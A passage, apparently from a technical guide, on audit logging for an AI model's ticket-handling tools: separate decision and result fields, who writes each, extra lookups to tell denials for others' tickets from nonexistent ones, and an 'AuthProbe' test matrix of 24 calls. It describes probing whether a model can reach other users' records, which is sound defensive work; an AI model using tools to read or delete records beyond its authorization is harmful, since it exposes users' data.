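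The log needs separate fields for decision and result because an allowed update can still fail. Separate fields also reveal missing checks. In the last row, the handler deleted a ticket with no recorded decision. An automatic alert for that combination could reveal an unprotected tool the first time it is used. The dispatcher should write the decision, and the code that reads or changes the record should write the result. If the handler wrote both, it could log "allowed" without checking anything.

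A lookup limited to the user's own tickets finds neither T-102 nor T-999, so the server needs an extra lookup, for the log only, to tell them apart. The distinction helps investigators because many denials for nonexistent tickets suggest that the model is inventing IDs, not taking them from a badly filtered search.

A record can be transferred or a permission withdrawn after the event, so each entry should also include the time and the record's owner and tenant at that moment. A conversation ID lets the auditor find the model input that contained the record ID. The log doesn't need the ticket's text. *AuthProbe* keeps only record IDs and status codes as evidence, which is enough to reproduce a finding without storing another copy of the victim's data.

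The test program can also check the log. The 24 calls in the matrix should produce 24 entries: six allowed, 12 denied because the ticket belongs to someone else, and six denied because the ticket doesn't exist.
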